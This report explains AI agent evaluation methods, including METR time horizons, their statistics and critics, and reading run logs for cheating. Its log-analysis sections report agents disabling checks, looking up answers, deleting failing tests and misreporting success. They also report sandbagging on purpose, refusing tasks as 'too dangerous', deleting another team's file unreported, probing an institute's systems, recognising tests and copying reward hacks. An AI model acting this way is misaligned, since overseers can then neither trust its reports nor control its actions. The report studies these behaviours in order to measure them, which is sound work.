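Two graders mark the report independently, using a rubric that the evaluator wrote before the agent started. The evaluator also requires a report to pass the second criterion in order to pass overall.

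| Criterion | Points | Grader A | Grader B | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gets the payback time right, counting every cost in the files (essential) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Names the source of each figure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Names a risk that could change the recommendation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains no invented facts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Is no longer than two pages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
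| **Total** | **10** | **6** | **10** | **7** |

The graders return to the two criteria on which they disagree and show each other the evidence. Averaging their totals and reporting 8 would treat a mistake in arithmetic as a difference of opinion.

For the payback time, Grader A shows Grader B the price quotation for the chargers. Grader B, who had checked the agent's division but not the files, changes the mark to 0.

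The disagreement about risk comes from the rubric's wording. The report mentions that savings would shrink if electricity prices rose. Grader A wanted an estimate of how large a rise would matter, but the criterion only requires the agent to name a risk, so Grader A awards the point. The graders can make the criterion stricter for future evaluations, but they shouldn't apply the new wording to this report unless they also regrade all the others. If they still disagree, a third grader could decide without knowing who gave which mark.

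The reconciled score is 7 out of 10, but the report fails because it didn't meet the essential criterion. This is the right result, since the company would lose money by following the recommendation. The evaluator should publish the original totals of 6 and 10 as well as the 7, so that readers can see how much the graders disagreed.

Before their discussion, the graders agreed on four of the six criteria, or 67%. But Grader B passed everything, and someone who passed everything without reading the report would have agreed with Grader A just as often. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

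kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Here observed agreement and chance agreement are both 67%, so kappa is 0. Six marks are far too few to judge the graders by, so the evaluator should calculate kappa over a larger batch. Suppose the graders mark 20 reports, which gives 120 pairs of marks, and agree on 85% of them. If Grader A passes 75% of the criteria and Grader B passes 80%, chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 65%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35, or about 0.57, which is moderate agreement. The evaluator should find out which criteria cause most of the disputes and rewrite them before anyone grades the remaining reports.

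## Turning repeated runs into numbers

Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times and succeeds seven times. Its estimated success rate is 70%, but with only ten runs, the true rate could still be far from that. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. Here the interval is roughly 40% to 89%.

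These figures come from Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples. If p is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs, the two ends of the interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

A simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is misleading when an agent succeeds every time. For ten successes in ten runs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though ten runs cannot prove that the agent never fails.

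| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 67% to 73% |

Ten times as many runs makes the interval only about three times narrower.

### Reliability

Small differences in the success rate matter a lot when an agent has to work every time. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of succeeding ten times in a row, a probability called pass^10. For the agent with seven successes in ten, pass^10 could be anywhere from 0.01% to 31%, depending on where in the interval its true success rate lies.

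If an agent succeeds c times in n runs, the standard estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Seven successes in ten runs give an estimated pass^3 of 35/120, or 29%. Cubing the 70% success rate gives 34%, but this method overestimates slightly on average because the measured rate is uncertain.

High reliability takes many runs to establish. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Thirty runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a 10% failure rate, and it takes about 300 such runs to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time.

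Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Their definition of reliability includes whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs and whether it copes with small changes to the task. Accuracy can rise without making repeated success much more likely. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest. A new version still succeeds on every task the old one did, and succeeds half the time on the tasks the old one failed. Average accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, but the chance of ten successes in a row on a randomly chosen task stays at about 50%.

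### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

Repeating a task shows how consistently an agent does that task but reveals little about how it would do on others. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

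Suppose an evaluator wants GPT-5's average success rate on tasks like these and can afford 120 runs. If the tasks with mixed results are coin tosses, the margins of error are as follows:

| Design | Total runs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks, 1 run each | 12 | ±28 points |
| 12 tasks, 10 runs each | 120 | ±24 points |
| 120 tasks, 1 run each | 120 | ±9 points |

The extra 108 runs hardly help if the evaluator uses them to repeat the same 12 tasks. Even unlimited runs would leave a margin of ±23 points, because the 12 tasks may happen to include too many that GPT-5 can do. An evaluator who treated the 120 runs as independent would report ±9 points, which is far too narrow.

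Some repeats are still necessary, because an average success rate across different tasks does not determine pass^k. Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on nearly half of the ThinkingBox tasks. If it had succeeded at its average rate of 66.5% on every task, it would have done so on about 0.03% of them.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

An average success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are. METR's time horizon deals with this by relating success to the time that a skilled person needs for each task. The calculation has four steps:

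1. *Time people.* Contractors with relevant experience do each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. If nobody has a usable time, a researcher or expert estimates it.
2. *Run the models.* Each model usually attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
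3. *Fit a curve.* A computer finds the S-shaped curve that best relates a model's success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. *Read off the horizons.* The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five.

The curve uses the same function σ as the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a task that takes a person time t,

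chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Here is a fit with invented results, chosen so that one can do it by hand:

| Human time | Successes | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 of 20 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 15 of 20 | 3 to 1 |
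| 4 hours | 10 of 20 | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 5 of 20 | 1 to 3 |

Every fourfold increase in task length divides the odds of success by three, so the slope is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. The odds are even at four hours, which is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 4 × (1/4)^(1/0.79) hours, or about 42 minutes.

Real curves are often flatter. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80% success, which implies a slope of about 0.6. The curve predicts 82% success on one-hour tasks, 66% on four-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. On a curve this flat, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. If the true rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, the 50% horizon would be nearly 17 hours.

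METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling. It repeatedly draws groups of similar tasks at random, then tasks within those groups, then attempts at those tasks, and fits a new curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. This method avoids treating repeated runs as new tasks.

### From 170 tasks to 228

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), first published as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR used 170 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, which cover software and machine-learning work, and from a set of very short tasks for testing models from before 2023. METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

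In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and revised or removed many of the old ones. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks (95% interval) | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 minutes (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6 to 7.5) |
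| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |

The older models' estimates mostly went down and the recent models' went up, so progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

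METR also moved its tests to Inspect, which made less difference. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with METR's old software and 270 with Inspect.

The additional long tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise, but people had done only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

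A five-hour horizon means that an agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours. The most common mistake is to read it as the time the agent can work by itself, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

One of the paper's main authors listed this and other misreadings in a January 2026 note for METR. The author also warned against treating the estimates as precise, and had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. It therefore matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

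Horizons also vary widely by kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other kinds of tasks, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Even within software, the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. The tasks have clear instructions, and a program can check the results. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should be a fair guide to how long a job takes. METR's note says the reason is unclear.

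A company can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR's tasks can't measure reliability that high. The author thought that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, the number the 3/n rule also gives. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, because if mistakes made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

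The 80% horizon is easier to measure, but it isn't independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same fitted curve, which has two parameters. Better results on long tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon.

Very long horizons are hard to define. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share the work. Most human projects that really take months involve colleagues and managers, but none of METR's tasks at the time of the note involved a conversation with a person. It is unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon would need a manager.

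The author still stood by the long-run trend. The horizons in the paper ranged from seconds to hours, so even a twofold error in one model's horizon made little difference to the growth rate.

### How much the analyst's choices matter

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR tested how much the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the best model on METR's tasks, depended on the method used to estimate it. He considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. METR's intervals already include this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty from the other choices he examined.

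| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with that correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is peculiar because better results on easy tasks *lower* the 50% horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so it fits badly if a model occasionally fails one. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter length, but the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

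Barry tried about ten other curves. Sensible alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope. METR's code had also mistakenly pulled all the slopes towards zero. METR corrected this that month, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

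The estimate fell with only private tasks mostly because this left out RE-Bench, whose five tasks are public. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5 on four of them. It seems more likely that these few tasks suited Opus 4.6, and so moved the estimate by hours, than that their answers had leaked. Opus 4.6 was also very good at other tasks that ask the agent to optimise something, Anthropic said it hadn't trained on METR's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

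Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest labelled times are therefore more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Barry corrected for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring the effect, and extrapolating back to no noise. He warned against relying on the exact results.

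Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR excludes them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. METR's follow-up on other fields, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), adjusted task lengths for human failures where data were available. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler made a similar adjustment to the main estimates, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

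ErnestScribbler's more important finding is that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Doubling all the horizons would leave the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it. Two such errors are plausible. Most of the longest tasks have estimated times, which may be systematically too long or too short. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish faster and make those tasks look shorter than they are. The real doubling time would then be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test this.

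### Running out of long tasks

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR noted that Claude Opus 4.6's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and none of METR's tasks took more than 30 hours. Cotra also acknowledged that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

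To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the model usually fails. Otherwise, the curve's shape on long tasks depends largely on the formula and on results from shorter tasks.

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The interval is narrower than Claude Opus 4.6's, but that doesn't mean METR knew Mythos Preview's horizon better. Resampling shows how the estimate varies with different selections of the existing tasks, not how it would change if METR added longer ones.

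The estimate still helped set a lower limit on Mythos Preview's horizon. The model was evidently good at tasks of several hours, and readers could use the estimate to reject a claim that its horizon was two hours. They could not use it to tell whether the horizon was 20 hours or 100, or to rank Mythos Preview against a slightly better model.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

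The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as one of them in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's headline measure is the 50% horizon, so "can complete" should mean succeeding about half the time.

These figures fit the earlier ones well. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Seven months of growth at the new rate would bring the best horizon to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI was reporting results for GPT-6 Astra. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours.

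With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. The 2025 paper's trend implied that models would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, in 2030. At the new rate, models starting from 40 hours in September 2026 would get there in the spring of 2027. This assumes that the rate holds and that horizons this long are still meaningful.

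The working week is also a rough figure, because some of the new tasks' lengths are estimates. If those estimates are about as accurate as METR's earlier ones, a task labelled 40 hours could easily take a typical engineer anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Errors for individual tasks partly cancel out over a large collection, but a tendency to overestimate all the long tasks would not. Kinniment and colleagues explain how they estimated difficulty in one appendix and present diagnostics of the time horizons in another.

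Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

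Both results concern abilities that matter for automating AI research and that developers can't easily train with automatic checks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist whose work on open-world evaluations makes similar points, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

A result of zero still has a margin of error. If METR's researchers had judged ten designs and rejected them all, the true rate of useful designs could be as high as 28%. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many human proposals would meet the same standard. In METR's earlier study of code changes, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human ones. Still, the contrast with the coding results is large, and a longer time horizon would not reveal this kind of weakness.

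### The critics

Some critics object that the headline figures are based on too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR found that dropping the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models. This is only a partial answer, because a model could still have practiced on problems similar to the private tasks.

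The same critic suspected that the time horizon might add little to a benchmark's ordinary accuracy score. A model that solves more tasks in a fixed set will usually have a longer horizon, so the two measures rank models in much the same order. But human time provides a unit for comparing different sets of tasks. *WeirdML time horizons* applied the idea to a separate machine-learning benchmark, using a language model's estimates of how long people would take. The horizons doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. This is close to the 4.3 months METR found for models since 2023, though the agreement is less impressive because both results use estimated human times.

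*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* found no strong theoretical reason why success should follow a logistic curve. METR chose the logistic curve mainly because a more flexible one would be harder to fit with so few tasks, and because it predicts held-out results about as well as most alternatives. The paper also noted that tasks which depend on live websites can become easier or harder after people have done them.

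Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about an hour, so part of the growth between them may have been unusually easy. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily, so this doesn't explain the fast growth since 2025. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every time horizon, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

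People also complain that METR underestimates models by testing them in simple scaffolds instead of the products that programmers use. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a separate set of tasks, and the candidates include Claude Code and Codex. Its staff have said that earlier comparisons with those two found no significant difference. Those comparisons are useful evidence about the models tested, but scaffolds and models both change quickly.

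The most serious objection is that the horizons greatly overstate the length of the tasks models can complete in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion.

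A gap this large wouldn't contradict METR, whose own work found differences of up to a hundredfold between fields and worse results on messier tasks. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it. But he argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. A growing gap would be more damaging, since METR defends the trend more firmly than any single estimate. However, four months is a short test. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon should only slightly more than double, and a factor of two is about the usual uncertainty in one of METR's estimates.

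## Reading the logs for cheating and hidden failures

A success rate or time horizon is only as reliable as the pass and fail results it is calculated from. An agent can pass by taking a shortcut or fail because the test is broken, and someone can usually tell by reading the run log.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old run logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In one SWE-bench Verified task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that kept triggering one of a program's built-in checks. CAISI reports that o4-mini disabled the check instead. The hidden tests passed, so the benchmark recorded a success.

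*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem in τ-bench Airline, which tests customer-service agents on simulated bookings. In one task, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changes only the price, so an agent can do the right thing and still fail. Other tasks had answer keys that contradicted the airline's written policy. The team judged 25 of the 50 tasks flawed. Dropping them raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents had reliably passed only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks.

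The team began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it may have dropped some that were merely hard. But researchers at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of those were among the ones the team dropped.

A correct score can also hide a weakness. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but the logs showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini.

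### Seven steps

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure and applies it to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden string.

1. *State the question.* The researchers wanted to know whether anything had made their Cybench results invalid.
2. *Collect the logs and choose a sample.* They removed incomplete runs, which left 1,247. A sample for reading should include passes and failures, long and short runs, suspiciously quick successes, and cases where an agent solved a hard task but failed an easier one.
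3. *Read by hand.* Scores were lower than expected. In some of the failed runs, agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.
4. *Turn the question into categories.* The researchers now asked how often agents refused. They defined four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries).
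5. *Automate the search.* Searching for words such as "sorry" missed refusals in other wording, so they had a language model read whole runs and apply the categories. Asking the model to cite the relevant passage makes its verdicts easier to check.
6. *Check the search against human labels.* On 400 runs, the model chose the right category 99% of the time. The check also turned up agents that gave up after claiming that the task was impossible, so the researchers added this to the definition of indirect refusal.
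7. *Report the results.* They counted refusals for each model. A report should also give the definitions and the search's error rates. If the question is about ability, the evaluator can rerun the refused tasks.

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so most searches will probably fall short of 99%. The person labelling the runs should also not know the model's decisions.

### How many cases a search misses

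When Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 look for flawed tasks in τ-bench Airline, it found 23 of the 25 they had identified by hand. Its recall, the share of real cases that a search finds, was 92%. It also flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks.

Suppose a search for cheating is exactly this accurate, and agents cheated in 50 of 2,000 runs. The search finds 46 of the 50, but it also flags 48% of the 1,950 honest runs, or 936, so people have to read 982 runs to confirm the 46. That false alarm rate is tolerable with 50 tasks, but here the evaluator would need a stricter definition or a second search to narrow the list.

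A real evaluator wouldn't know that there were 50 cases, but could estimate the total by dividing the confirmed cases by the recall (46 / 0.92 = 50). This estimate is uncertain because the recall comes from only 25 cases. Wilson's formula gives a range of 75% to 98% for the recall, so the search may have missed between 1 and 15 cases.

Reading some of the unflagged runs is a good further check. But if the evaluator read 100 of the 1,018 and found no cheating, the 3/n rule would still allow for about 30 missed cases.

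Judge models also tend to miss more as runs get longer. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, noticed that their judge model missed signs of cheating in runs of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for known patterns, had the judge reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and had a person settle the rest. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with an oversensitive search, combining the verdicts of several models, and giving those models each task's intended solution.

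### How common cheating is

Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. The agent may find an answer it wasn't meant to have, or satisfy the grader without doing the work. By this definition, an agent can cheat without breaking any stated rule.

Successful cheating was rare in CAISI's logs, accounting for 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on an internal test of exploiting known security flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 0.1% for looking up answers and 0.2% for gaming the grader. These are lower bounds, and unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

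Kouremetis and colleagues found far more cheating on Cybench in July 2026 than CAISI had. They tested 22 models on 23 of its tasks, with web search and without telling them not to cheat. Agents passed with some sign of cheating in 78 of 506 runs (15%). Those runs made up 37.1% of all passes. The models were newer than CAISI's and had dedicated search tools, and the researchers defined cheating broadly. They suspect that other evaluators' instructions suppressed cheating, but that probably doesn't explain the gap with CAISI, whose Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up answers either.

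The 37.1% is good evidence that raw scores can mislead, but it doesn't measure dishonesty well, because nobody had told the agents not to search for solutions. When the researchers forbade it, agents still tried to cheat in 18.6% of runs, down from 33.0%. A sterner warning reduced this to 8.5%.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. One task was impossible because the institute had misconfigured it. A list of scores would show only that the agent failed this task, but the agent had kept looking for a way around the problem until it tried to get into the institute's own systems and set off a security alert.

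The most current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

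Two of Google's newer models differed widely: Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Small differences in the ranking mean little, because cheating in one run out of five on a single scenario would add 0.8 points to a model's average, more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Agents can cheat much more often when they work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated without seeing another agent do it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat agents that share a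 workspace as independent runs.

### Scoring the runs that involve cheating

Claude Opus 4.8's results in Kouremetis and colleagues' study show how much the treatment of cheating can matter. With no instruction against cheating, the agent passed 19 of 23 tasks. It cheated in 15 runs, passing 11 and failing 4.

| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Accept every pass | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Count cheating as failure | 8 of 23 (35%) |
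| Discard the runs with cheating | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Rerun all the tasks with a rule against cheating | 20 of 23 (87%) |

The 35% figure is far too low an estimate of the agent's ability. All 20 passes in the rerun were clean, so the agent must have solved at least 12 of the 15 tasks on which it had previously cheated. Discarding the runs with cheating is no better, because agents may cheat mostly on tasks they find hard, which would leave mainly the easy ones.

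The best way to measure ability is to close the loophole, state the rule and run the task again. The wording of the rule may matter, since Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 14 tasks under the sternest warning. Each task was run only once, so this could be chance, or the warning could have made the agent too cautious. A company choosing an agent for unsupervised work should count cheating as failure, because it needs the work done within its rules. Accepting every pass is hard to defend for either purpose. CAISI's *Background* to its findings points out that doing so penalises models that follow the instructions more closely.

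Evaluators can't always rerun tests before a result is due. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The other two figures would put it far ahead of both.

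METR considered none of the three figures robust. It was right to publish all three, because a reader who saw only one could not have known how much it depended on the scoring rule.

### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about the evaluation environment. Models can notice clues that evaluators overlook. For example, error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, displayed a folder name containing the word "benchmark".

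Agents recognising that they are being tested is a more serious problem for tests of conduct than for tests of ability. An agent that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. A genuine success is still evidence of ability even if the agent knew it was being tested, as Kapoor and colleagues argued about their App Store test.

A failure is less reliable evidence of a model's ability, because the model may have a reason to do badly. In tests that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on science questions and should answer incorrectly on purpose, which would make a capability score too low. One warning sign is an agent that fails easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind.

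Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, so if a model never mentions a test in its log, that is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one.

This makes very low rates of cheating hard to interpret. A model can recognise a test even when the scenarios are private, as Gray Swan's are. METR said that it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

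Logs from ordinary use can help separate these explanations, since agents there have less reason to suspect a test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. If a model cheats much more in sessions like these than on comparable test tasks, its test results probably understate how much it cheats.

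### Publishing the logs

Published logs let outsiders find errors that the evaluator missed and that can't be found from the scores. The maintainers of SWE-bench post logs for the entries on their leaderboard, so when users discovered that agents could look up fixes in a project's stored history, other people could check how much this had affected the rankings. CAISI learned from other evaluators' logs that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had left it on.

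There are good reasons to withhold logs too. They can contain private information, trade secrets, and the tasks and answers of a test the evaluator wants to reuse. Like the App Store logs, they can also help later agents that find them online.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details from logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. CAISI suggests releasing logs for a representative subset of tasks. However, the terms of controlled access can limit an evaluator's independence. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and METR's report needed OpenAI's approval. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

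A sensible policy for most evaluators would be to pick some tasks at random, publish every log from them, including the failures, and then retire those tasks. At least one outside group should be able to read the remaining logs and publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.

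## Checking results against real work

An agent can score well without cheating and still add little to its users' work. The main argument for realistic tasks is that they predict a model's contribution better than ordinary benchmarks do. Measurement specialists call this predictive validity. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, list it among the open research problems from a workshop of more than 40 experts. They recommend field tests, such as monitored trials with real users.

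### What a fair test would need

Suppose 30 models each had a benchmark score and a score on realistic tasks. A fair comparison of the two scores would measure what each model contributed to real work and check which score predicted that contribution better. The contribution would have to be measured separately from both scores. If it were measured with another set of graded tasks, the realistic-task score would have an unfair advantage because the two sets of tasks would be similar.

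The number of models also matters. With only six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Showing that one kind of score predicts better than the other takes far more data, because the two tend to rise together.

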